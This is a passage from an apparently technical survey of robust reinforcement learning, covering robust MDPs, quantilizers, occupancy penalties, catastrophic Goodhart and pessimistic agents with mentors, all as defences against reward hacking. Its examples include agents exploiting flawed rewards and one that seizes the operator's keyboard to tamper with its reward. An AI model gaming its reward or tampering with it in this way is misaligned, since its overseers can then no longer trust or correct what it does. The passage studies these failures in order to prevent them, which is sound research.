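The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This gives the right answer if the set is rectangular, meaning that the probabilities after one state and action can take their worst values whatever they are elsewhere. (Two uncertain numbers that each range freely over an interval fill a rectangle.)

Rectangularity makes the problem tractable because the planner can solve many small problems instead of one large one. A building with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 state–action pairs. With only two possible models for each pair, there would be 2^10,000 combinations, but a rectangular set lets the planner compare the two models for each pair separately. For general sets the problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient method solves every case.

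A rectangular set makes the agent too cautious, because it includes combinations of errors that could never occur together. Suppose the robot's indoor route crosses two lobbies, and every morning a cleaner mops exactly one of them. Crossing a dry lobby takes 1 minute and crossing a wet one takes 5, so the route always takes 6 minutes. A rectangular set allows both lobbies to be wet, which gives a worst case of 10 minutes. The robot therefore goes around the outside of the building, which takes 8 minutes, and loses 2 minutes every day.

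Statistical errors have a similar effect. If each of ten independent estimates has a 5% chance of being as bad as the set allows, the chance that all ten are that bad is about one in ten trillion, but a rectangular planner still plans for that case. The robot in inverse reward design that assumed the worst reward separately at every step was pessimistic in the same way.

### Learning robust policies

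DR-SAC applies worst-case planning to tasks with continuous actions, such as firing a lander's engines with varying force. It learns from recorded data, estimates the nominal model with a neural network that generates possible next states, and plans for the worst model within a fixed KL divergence. Cui and colleagues trained it in unmodified simulators and then changed the physics:

| Test | DR-SAC | Comparison |
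|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, engine power changed by 20% | Average reward of 240 | All other methods below 180 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), damping of the back leg changed by up to 50% | Above 6,300 | SAC, the same algorithm without robustness, falls below 5,950 |

With engine power reduced by 30%, DR-SAC received 9.8 times as much reward as SAC. The ratio is this large partly because SAC received so little. In HalfCheetah, the gain was only about 6%. DR-SAC took up to 2.6 times as long to train as SAC, while an earlier robust method took 5 to 23 times as long as DR-SAC.

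These results go beyond the guarantee, because a lander with weaker engines reaches states to which the nominal model may give almost no probability, so its KL divergence from that model can be huge. The cautious policy seems to have left a margin that also helped against changes outside the set.

An agent can also learn a robust policy by acting in its training environment, but the worst-case models may lead to states that it rarely visits in training. Ghosh and colleagues show that for sets based on chi-squared divergence, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1 + σ, where σ is the size of the set, so raising σ from 1 to 3 doubles it. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the hardest cases. For KL sets, the number of samples needed grows as the rarest possible transition becomes rarer, because the agent has to observe that transition before it can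 plan for a world where it is common.

A more cautious learner does not always need more data. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Liu, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies problems whose transition probabilities are linear in known features. Its upper bound on the learner's average loss is proportional to the smaller of 1/ρ and the number of steps in an episode, where ρ is the uncertainty level. In episodes of 100 steps, raising ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts this bound to a tenth.

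### Sets of rewards

The same method applies when the transition model is right and the reward is uncertain. This case is easier because an error in the reward function does not change where a given policy takes the agent. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, use this fact to drop the rectangularity assumption. Their uncertainty set is coupled because it limits the total error in the reward table, so a large error in one entry leaves less room for errors in the others.

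If the total is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, and it may not exceed α, the worst-case return of a policy is

J(π, R₀) − α · √(Σ μ(s, a)²),

where R₀ is the written reward and μ is the policy's occupancy measure. The worst reward in the set concentrates the error where the agent spends its time. A policy that does one thing constantly therefore loses the full α, while one that divides its time evenly among 16 state–action pairs loses only a quarter of it.

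Suppose the parcel robot can earn 8 points a step by scanning the same parcel forever, or 5 points a step by making deliveries, which involve 16 equally frequent state–action pairs. Repeated scanning is worth nothing to the designer, so the set contains the true reward only if α is at least 8.

| Errors the set allows | Worst case for scanning | Worst case for delivering |
|---|---|---|
| Total error up to 3 | 5 | 4.25 |
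| Total error up to 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Error up to 8 in every entry separately | 0 | −3 |

With a total of 8, the robot delivers parcels. The rectangular set in the last row also contains the true reward, but it subtracts 8 from both policies, so the robot keeps scanning. A larger set is therefore not necessarily safer. The coupled set also has a drawback, because it penalises any concentrated activity, including useful work such as holding a door open.

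Gadot and colleagues tested both kinds of set on a small problem whose true rewards had correlated errors unknown to the agent. In the worst 5% of 1,000 trials, the coupled set gave better returns, and its results depended less on choosing the right α. They note that finding a comparable method for coupled errors in the transition model remains an open problem.

The formula for the coupled set also shows that planning for the worst reward can be equivalent to regularisation, adding a term to the objective that favours certain kinds of policy. Gadot and colleagues relate this to earlier results of the same kind for rectangular sets. Eysenbach and Levine (2022) connected robustness with maximum-entropy learning, which rewards an agent for randomising its actions, and Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) extended the equivalence to uncertain transition models.

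An example with a single choice shows why randomising helps. Suppose two actions are worth 5 points each and the combined error, measured as above, is at most 1. An agent that always takes the same action can count on only 4 points, while one that tosses a coin can count on 5 − 0.71 = 4.29 on average, because no permitted error can lower both actions' values by a full point. A designer who adds a bonus for randomness to stabilise training may therefore also get some robustness, but only against the errors that the bonus corresponds to.

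### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Worst-case planning can make an agent give up a large gain to avoid a small loss. Suppose the gate is open between 60% and 95% of the time. The short cut is worth at least 6 points and the corridor is worth 7, so the robot takes the corridor. But if the probability is 60%, the short cut earns only 1 point less than the corridor, and if it is 95%, the short cut earns 2.5 points more. A robot that minimises its worst-case regret takes the short cut instead. If it can randomise, it takes the short cut about 71% of the time, which limits its expected regret to about 0.71 points in either case.

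In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) apply this idea to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict people's preferences between responses, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for those preferences.

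The Wasserstein distance measures how far one has to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into another. Wang and colleagues use it to define a set of possible distributions over rewards. Only the average reward of each response affects the result, so for each prompt the set amounts to requiring that the errors in the scores add up to at most δ.

Let rᵢ be the score of response i and πᵢ the probability that the language model produces it. Maximising the worst-case value then means maximising

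Σ πᵢrᵢ − δ · max πᵢ,

because the worst error falls entirely on the most probable response. Minimising the worst-case regret means maximising

Σ πᵢrᵢ − max (rᵢ − δπᵢ),

because regret is greatest when a response that the model neglects turns out to be better than its score. For three responses with scores of 3, 2 and 0, the two rules give these probabilities:

| δ | Best worst-case value | Smallest worst-case regret |
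|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 2 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 75%, 25%, 0% |
| 6 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 56%, 39%, 6% |

The value rule spreads probability to avoid relying on any one response, and at δ = 6 it produces the worst response as often as the best. The regret rule hedges mainly among responses that could be the best. Wang and colleagues prove that if the scores rank the responses correctly, the regret rule achieves at least as much true value as the value rule, even when the sizes of the scores are wrong. Neither rule helps when δ is very small, because both then follow the proxy completely, or when δ is very large, because both then choose almost at random.

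A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the training algorithm works with a sample. It adds a bonus to the scores of sampled responses, based on an estimate of which ones would cause the most regret if the model neglected them. It also increases δ as the model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is more likely to be wrong further from that point.

The experiments used one reward model to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and a stronger reward model to evaluate the results. The stronger model stood in for people's true preferences. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of comparisons. The table gives each method's largest improvement, as measured by the stronger reward model.

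| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO (standard training) | 1.27 |
| PPO (standard training) | 1.20 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

Planning for the worst-case value did worse than making no allowance for error. The regret method's advantage depends on its details, since a simpler version that gave the whole bonus to one sampled response reached only 1.17, below both standard methods. Regret is also not always the safer criterion. In the inverse reward design example, the robot went through the lava when it planned using regret.

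Wang and colleagues chose the starting value of δ by comparing the two reward models on a pilot sample, and used the stronger model to tune the remaining settings. The peaks in the table also come from the point in training where the stronger model's score was highest. A designer with only the flawed reward model would have to guess both how much error to allow for and when to stop training.

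## Limiting how far the agent departs from trusted behaviour

Worst-case planning works only if the designer can say how wrong a reward or model might be. Many designers cannot, but they know a way of doing the job that rarely causes serious harm, such as the way human couriers deliver parcels. They can use this as a base policy. The agent still optimises its flawed reward, but the designer limits how far its behaviour may depart from the base policy.

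### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simple version of this idea, an agent she called a quantilizer. It ranks actions by their expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each action (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). With q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches the highest-scoring action that the base distribution ever produces.

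A quantilizer with q = 0.1 discards the lower-ranked 90% of the base distribution and makes everything in the top 10% ten times as likely. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

Suppose the parcel robot chooses among daily plans of the kind human couriers make. The plans' proxy scores follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. One plan in 10,000 does 1,000 points of damage that the proxy doesn't count, so imitating the couriers does 0.1 points of harm on average. In the worst case, all the harmful plans are among the highest-scoring plans.

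| q | Average proxy score | Largest expected harm | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 0.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.1 | 67.5 | 1 | 66.5 |
| 0.01 | 76.7 | 10 | 66.7 |
| 0.001 | 83.7 | 100 | −16.3 |

A maximiser would pick the highest-scoring plan, and if that plan were harmful, it would lose about 900 points every day. The quantilizer avoids this but gives up some performance. At q = 0.1 its average score is 67.5, although plans scoring above 80 exist, and it never uses an excellent plan that no courier would think of.

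Taylor proved that no other strategy does better than a quantilizer under the same limit on harm. If a strategy may make each action at most ten times as likely as it is among the people being imitated, it scores best by making the highest-scoring actions ten times as likely and never taking the rest. The limit also covers indirect harm. An agent that accepts any good enough result might build a maximiser to get it, but a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times as likely to do that as the people it imitates.

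The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If couriers had a 5% chance of a serious accident on each plan, a 0.1-quantilizer could have a 50% chance. The guarantee also weakens when the agent quantilizes many choices separately. With q = 0.5 and 20 choices, a robot can make a harmful sequence 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Quantilizing whole policies avoids this, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a multi-step version.

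### When the proxy misses good things as well as bad

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true performance into the proxy and an omitted part. Taylor's guarantee assumes the omitted part is never positive, so the proxy may overrate a plan but never underrate it.

Suppose instead that 90% of courier plans include something useful that the proxy misses, such as helping visitors find their way, which is worth 10 points, and the other 10% do 90 points of damage. The omitted part averages zero, so an imitator loses nothing. But the damaging plans may be the top-scoring tenth, in which case a 0.1-quantilizer loses 90 points on every plan it picks. If the omitted part can be arbitrarily good on some plans, it can offset arbitrarily large damage on others, and Carey proves that only pure imitation then has any guarantee. If the omitted part can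 be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimisation.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing them. In each, an agent trained on the proxy alone found a way to cheat. A car rewarded for being far to the right stayed on a hill instead of driving to the finish, a one-legged hopper rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than these agents on all three tasks, but they beat plain imitation only on the hopper, and by a substantial margin only at q = 0.01. On the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the one task where the theory offered a guarantee. A small q leaves little data to learn from, since the top 1% of 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

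### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

A quantilizer caps the change in each action's probability. Most methods for training neural networks instead penalize the average departure from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues worked out how large the penalty should be if the designer knows how closely the proxy tracks the true reward in ordinary behaviour.

They call a proxy r-correlated if, over the states and actions that the base policy visits, its correlation with the true reward is r > 0. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes "proxies" that never tracked the goal, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The base policy's true reward is also a natural threshold for failure, since a designer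 whose agent earns less would have done better to use the base policy.

A reward learned from data can meet this condition. If its mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 20% of the variance of the true reward, r is at least 0.8.

Let μ be the occupancy measure of the new policy and μ₀ that of the base policy. The chi-squared divergence between them is

χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀,

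where the sum runs over all states and actions. A policy that does only half of what the base policy does, twice as often, has a divergence of 1. One that does only a fifth of it, five times as often, has a divergence of 4. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. The formula comes from writing the proxy as r times the true reward plus a remainder, with both rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The remainder then has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Moving from the base policy to the new one can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so the square root in the formula is the most that the remainder could have contributed to the proxy gain. The rest of the gain must come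 from the true reward, and dividing it by r converts it into the true reward's units.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. If the divergence is 1, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

A weaker correlation increases the factor 1/r, but it also makes the remainder larger, so a worse proxy doesn't give a better guarantee. At a divergence of 1, the bound can guarantee a gain of at most 0.5 when r is 0.8, and at most 0.15 when r is 0.3.

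The bound is zero for the base policy, so an agent that exactly maximises the right-hand side of the formula never does worse than the base policy. It may not do better, though. Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some policy is better under both rewards, yet no policy has a bound above zero. The theorem also requires that the agent never do anything the base policy never does, because doing so would make the divergence infinite.

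### Why the penalty should cover states

When companies train language models on human feedback, they usually penalise the KL divergence between the new and original models' distributions over responses. This penalty compares actions, but in a task with many steps, a small change in actions can greatly change which states the agent reaches.

Suppose the parcel robot has a discount factor of 0.999 and works in a building with a basement it cannot leave once inside. The base policy enters the basement on 0.01% of the steps it takes outside it, and so spends 9% of its discounted time there. A new policy that enters on 1% of those steps spends 91% of its discounted time there. The two policies choose differently on about one step in a hundred outside the basement and behave identically inside it. Averaged over discounted time, the KL divergence between their action probabilities is only about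 0.003, but the chi-squared divergence between their occupancy measures is about 8.

Something similar happened in one of Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, in which an agent gave insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The agent usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but the patient's glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on action probabilities don't work in general. For any divergence in a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared, and any scaling of the penalty, there is a problem in which the penalised score rises while the true reward falls below that of the base policy.

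The distinction disappears for a chatbot that sees one prompt and writes one response, because the response does not affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect it to matter again as developers train language models over long conversations and with tools.

### Chi-squared and KL penalties

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio μ/μ₀ over the new policy's behaviour, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. Which of two policies has moved further can therefore depend on the measure used.

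| New policy | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Does half of what the base policy does, twice as often | 0.69 | 1 |
| Spends 1% of its time on something the base policy does one time in a million | 0.08 | 100 |

The policy in the second row is more worrying, because the correlation between proxy and true reward gives almost no information about such rare behaviour. A KL penalty hardly discourages it.

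Kwa and colleagues show how badly this can go when the reward's error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that a response's score exceeds t is 1/t³ under the base policy, and that responses with huge scores are really no better than average. An agent could use such responses on a small share of occasions and otherwise behave as before:

| Score of the extreme responses | Share of the time the agent uses them | Proxy gain | KL | √χ² |
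|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.22 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.03 | 1,000,000 |

The proxy gain grows tenfold while the KL divergence shrinks, so however heavily the designer weights a KL penalty, the agent can find a policy of this kind with an arbitrarily high penalised score but a true value no better than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The chi-squared penalty prevents it in this example because the penalty grows faster than the gain. But it too would fail if the tails were so heavy that the variance was infinite, as with the Cauchy distribution, because the correlation r would then be undefined.

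With light-tailed error, weakening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true value. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found tails consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward might have heavy tails, which are common in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi study selection for a proxy score when goal and error are both normally distributed. They find that selecting harder still raises the goal, even if goal and error are correlated, as long as the goal varies more than the error.

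### Results with a penalty on occupancy

Computing the occupancy measure of a neural-network policy exactly is impractical. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's. Its output estimates the ratio μ/μ₀, which the algorithm uses to reduce the reward for states and actions that occur much more often under the agent than under the base policy. They call the method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO).

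They tested it on three of Pan and colleagues' simulations, as well as a small gridworld and a language model. For the language model, a small reward model supplied the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. In the insulin task, the true reward measured health and the proxy measured cost. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for the first two tasks.

| Training | Traffic | Glucose | Human feedback |
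|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | Not run |

Without a penalty, the agents did far worse than the base policy. With the chi-squared penalty on occupancy, they closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks. The KL penalty on actions did nearly as well in the traffic task but gave no improvement in the glucose task, where small changes in dosing add up. In the human-feedback task, chi-squared penalties on occupancy and on actions are equivalent, and they did only slightly better than KL. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on the "true" reward in that task because it was a larger reward model that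 could also be hacked.

In the pandemic simulation, the best method, a KL penalty on states, closed only about a fifth of the gap. The good policies there may have been too far from the base policy to reach under any of these penalties.

All these figures also use the best penalty weight for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by measuring the true reward. Under the theory, the recommended weight is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, but a designer who can't observe the true reward has to guess r.

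### Planning for the worst correlated reward

ORPO optimises one proxy and subtracts a penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead uses worst-case planning over a set of rewards, as in a robust Markov decision process. The set contains every reward whose correlation with the proxy is r under the base policy. The agent maximises its return under the worst reward in the set, which an imagined adversary picks after seeing the agent's policy.

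The adversary's choice has an exact formula. Let P be the proxy, scaled so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and let G be the agent's proxy gain. With the true reward on the same scale, the worst reward is

R\* = rP − √(1 − r²) × (μ/μ₀ − 1 − GP) / √(χ² − G²).

The first term supplies the required correlation with the proxy. The second lowers the reward wherever the agent goes more often than the base policy, except to the extent that a high proxy reward accounts for the extra visits. Averaging R\* over the agent's behaviour gives the quantity that the agent maximises:

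rG − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

This is also the smallest true gain that the assumptions allow. We can compare it with Laidlaw and colleagues' bound using the same r of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation:

| Chi-squared divergence | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Max-min bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

At a divergence of 1, the agent has changed its behaviour only in direct proportion to the proxy, so the adversary has nothing else to exploit and the true gain is exactly 0.8. At larger divergences the two bounds are nearly equal, and both reach zero at a divergence of about 2.8. A little algebra shows that they reach zero together for any r and any positive proxy gain. The max-min bound therefore gives a better estimate of the guaranteed gain, but it certifies no additional policies as improvements.

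The correlation places no limit on the true reward where the base policy never goes, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily low there. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that ORPO's policies still visited such places in some tasks, because its discriminator had too little training to detect them. They trained their own discriminator for longer. The table compares the resulting policies on a scale where the base policy's worst case is 0.

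| Task | True reward: base policy | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Human feedback | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

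The max-min policies had a far better worst-case return in most tasks, though they were trained to maximise it. ORPO earned more true reward in three of five tasks. That comparison favours ORPO, because its penalty weight was again chosen for the best true reward, while Liu, Sun and Zheng chose r by the worst-case return.

Every worst-case figure is negative, so none of these policies is guaranteed to do at least as well as the base policy. An exact optimiser could have achieved a worst case of 0 by copying the base policy. The trained agents fell short of the theoretical guarantee, presumably because of errors in estimating μ/μ₀ and in training.

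The results also depend heavily on r. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. The max-min policy earned more true reward than the base policy at only two of them in the traffic task, and at three in each of the pandemic and glucose tasks. They suggest estimating r from a sample of the base policy's behaviour for which the designer can supply the true reward. With 100 independent labels and a measured correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86, and a cautious designer would use the lower end.

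A designer who knows that the true reward is a weighted sum of certain features can restrict the adversary to varying the weights. This version had the best true reward in the pandemic task, at −9.9. The designer can also see from the adversary's weights which features the agent could most easily exploit. When the true reward involved a feature the designer had not included, this version lost much of its worst-case advantage.

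### Learned imitators as anchors

These methods assume that the base policy is trustworthy in every situation the agent might encounter. For a language model, the base policy is usually another network trained to imitate people. Cohen and colleagues argued in 2024 that such an imitator constrains the agent only weakly in new situations.

A Bayesian imitator of the parcel couriers shows why. Suppose nobody has recorded what couriers do when the scanner shows a certain error message. The imitator has to spread its probability over several hypotheses, including 1% on the hypothesis that couriers scan the same parcel all day. Real couriers would never do this, but an agent that does has a KL divergence from the imitator of only ln 100 ≈ 4.6 for the whole day. After the first few repeated scans, the imitator puts most of its probability on this hypothesis and predicts more of the same, so further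 scans add almost nothing to the penalty. Over 1,000 scans the penalty averages less than 0.005 per scan, while each scan earns a point.

Changing the measure doesn't remove the problem. The chi-squared divergence over the whole day is 99, a much larger penalty, but it also stops growing. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could scan the same parcel every time the message appeared. The limit on the agent's behaviour is only as tight as the imitator's predictions of what people would refuse to do are accurate, and those predictions are least reliable in situations that nobody has demonstrated.

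### Good behaviour that is far from the base policy

A penalty for departing from the base policy discourages improvements as well as cheating. Suppose the base policy earns a proxy reward of 6, an honest policy improves this to 10 at a divergence of 4, and a cheating policy earns 20 at a divergence of 6. The agent prefers the honest policy to the base policy only if the penalty is below 1 point per unit of divergence, and prefers it to cheating only if the penalty is above 5, so no penalty makes it choose the honest policy. If the cheating policy had a divergence of 20, any penalty between 0.63 and 1 would do so.

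Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often a suitable penalty exists. In each of four gridworlds, they took a safe starting policy, a policy that had learned to cheat, and a policy trained on the true reward. They looked for any penalty that would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. They did this for ten training runs, with two divergences and two ways of turning the agents' value estimates into policies.

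| Gridworld | Runs with a suitable penalty, softmax policies | Runs with a suitable penalty, mostly greedy policies |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 40–60% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 40–50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 0–30% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% |

This is a serious problem for the approach, but it doesn't show what ORPO would have learned, because Opryshko and colleagues ranked three existing policies and did not train any with the penalty. Training might have found a fourth policy that was honest, closer to the starting policy, and still an improvement on it.

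Modification-considering value learning (MCVL) controls which experiences the agent learns from, instead of limiting its behaviour. The agent first learns a reward model and a value function from data that contain no cheating. When it later receives a reward that differs noticeably from the model's prediction, it makes two copies of itself and trains one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores both copies with its current reward model and value function. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience.

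In Box Moving, for example, the agent is supposed to move a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives it 5 points each time it presses the cell. An agent that learned to press the cell repeatedly would push the box down. The agent judges that policy to be worse by its existing standards, so it rejects the experience. When Opryshko and colleagues changed the layout so that collecting the 5 points did not interfere with moving the box up, the agent accepted the experience.

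Across the four gridworlds and three simulated robots, MCVL performed about as well as training on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the flawed reward. Training the robots with MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. If an MCVL agent's scores are always within 5 points of the true value, it will reject any experience that would lower the true value of its policy by more than 10 points.

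The designer still has to supply data in which the reward can be trusted. Without such data in Box Moving, MCVL exploited the flawed reward just as the ordinary learner did, but 300 steps of safe training were enough to prevent this in every run. If the early data already contain the flaw, the agent learns it as part of its values. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, Opryshko and colleagues note, an agent that had learned to value boosts would have no reason to reject circling forever to collect them. In Tomato Watering, where a bucket on the agent's head makes every plant look watered, the method worked only when the researchers gave it a model of the world whose predictions the bucket did not distort.

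Much of the benefit may also come from the early data alone. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the check on new experiences and froze the reward model after the safe training, the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The check mattered when the frozen model contained errors. In Absent Supervisor, for example, removing it led the agent to cheat.

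## Learning with a set of hypotheses instead of one prior

A Bayesian imitator constrains an agent only weakly in new situations, partly because it has to assign a probability to everything, even things it has no evidence about. Some researchers therefore let an agent hold a range of probabilities for the same event, without saying which is more likely.

### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight drew the underlying distinction between risk and uncertainty. A gambler at a roulette wheel faces risk, because the wheel's construction fixes the odds. Someone wondering what a competitor will invent next year has no comparable basis for assigning odds, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty.

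Suppose the parcel robot arrives after hours and can leave a parcel at the front desk or with the night porter. The desk passes on exactly half of such parcels by morning. The porter passes on somewhere between 20% and 90%, and his rate changes from night to night for reasons nobody understands. A Bayesian robot has to average over the possible rates. If it treats them all as equally likely, it expects 55% and chooses the porter. It would choose the desk if its prior averaged 45%, and nothing the robot knows favours one prior over the other.

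The alternative is to keep the whole range. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that contains its own boundary and every weighted average of its members. (Adding the averages never changes the worst case, because an average can't be lower than the lowest value that goes into it.) The lower expectation of a quantity f is its smallest expected value over the set C:

E̲[f] = min over P in C of E_P[f].

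A maximin agent chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. The lower expectation is 20% for the porter and 50% for the desk, so the maximin robot uses the desk.

The robot would also turn down bets that a Bayesian would take. If it bets one point at even odds that the porter will deliver, its worst expected result is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If it bets against him, the worst is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so it declines both bets. A Bayesian who gives the porter a 55% chance of delivering takes the first. Philosophers and statisticians studied such sets of probabilities long before machine-learning researchers did, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* recounts.

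### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Robust planners usually fix their uncertainty set in advance. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, rebuild the set from the agent's beliefs at every step. Their agent starts with a prior over world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. Each model predicts observations and rewards from the whole history. The agent adds models to the set, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case return across the set.

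Suppose the parcel robot assigns 60% probability to a dry floor, 30% to a damp one and 10% to an icy one. The fast route is worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 under these three models, and the slow route is worth 0.5 under all of them. An ordinary Bayesian values the fast route at 0.76 and takes it. With β = 0.8, the pessimistic robot keeps the dry and damp models and also takes the fast route, which is worth at least 0.7 under both. With β = 0.95, it has to keep the icy model too, so it takes the slow route.

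An agent this cautious would explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, who can choose an action for it. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that world. It asks if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. If the agent can guarantee 0.5, the sampled mentor would earn 0.8 and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, it asks 15% of the time. It always asks when it can't guarantee anything above zero.

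Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent may also earn more than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, with at least the probability

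1 − (1 − β)/(c · w),

the agent never causes it for the first time, at any point in its life. Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The proof imagines a twin of the true world that is identical until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever afterwards, and c is the twin's prior probability divided by w. As with Leike and Hutter's "hell" world, no evidence counts against the twin until the event happens. If β is high enough, the twin stays in the set and makes any plan that causes the event look worthless.

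Cohen and Hutter thus use the trap that caught AIXI as a safeguard, and the mentor tries new things instead of the agent. The designer doesn't need to describe the catastrophe or even think of it. But harmless and beneficial events also have twins, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will leave every beneficial innovation to its mentor too.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, a 95% assurance requires β = 99.99995%, while β = 99% gives no assurance. Cohen and Hutter point out that the agent could first raise w by watching the mentor for a long time. If w reached 90%, β could drop to 99.9955%.

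The proofs assume that the agent's lists include the true world and the mentor's policy, and that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum. A list of every computable world would almost certainly include the true one, but no computer could calculate the posterior over it. The agent is guaranteed to avoid the catastrophe only if the mentor never causes it. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

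Cohen and Hutter argue informally that pessimism might also discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose an operator types in the rewards. One model predicts that the reward is whatever number someone types, and another predicts that it reflects the operator's satisfaction. Seizing the keyboard might be worth 1 under the first model and 0.1 under the second, while honest work is worth 0.7 under both. A Bayesian agent has a reason to seize the keyboard to learn which model is right, but the pessimistic agent keeps working because it compares the worst cases, 0.1 and 0.7. The argument holds only if the second model stays among the most probable ones, and Cohen and Hutter do not claim to have settled the question.

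### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

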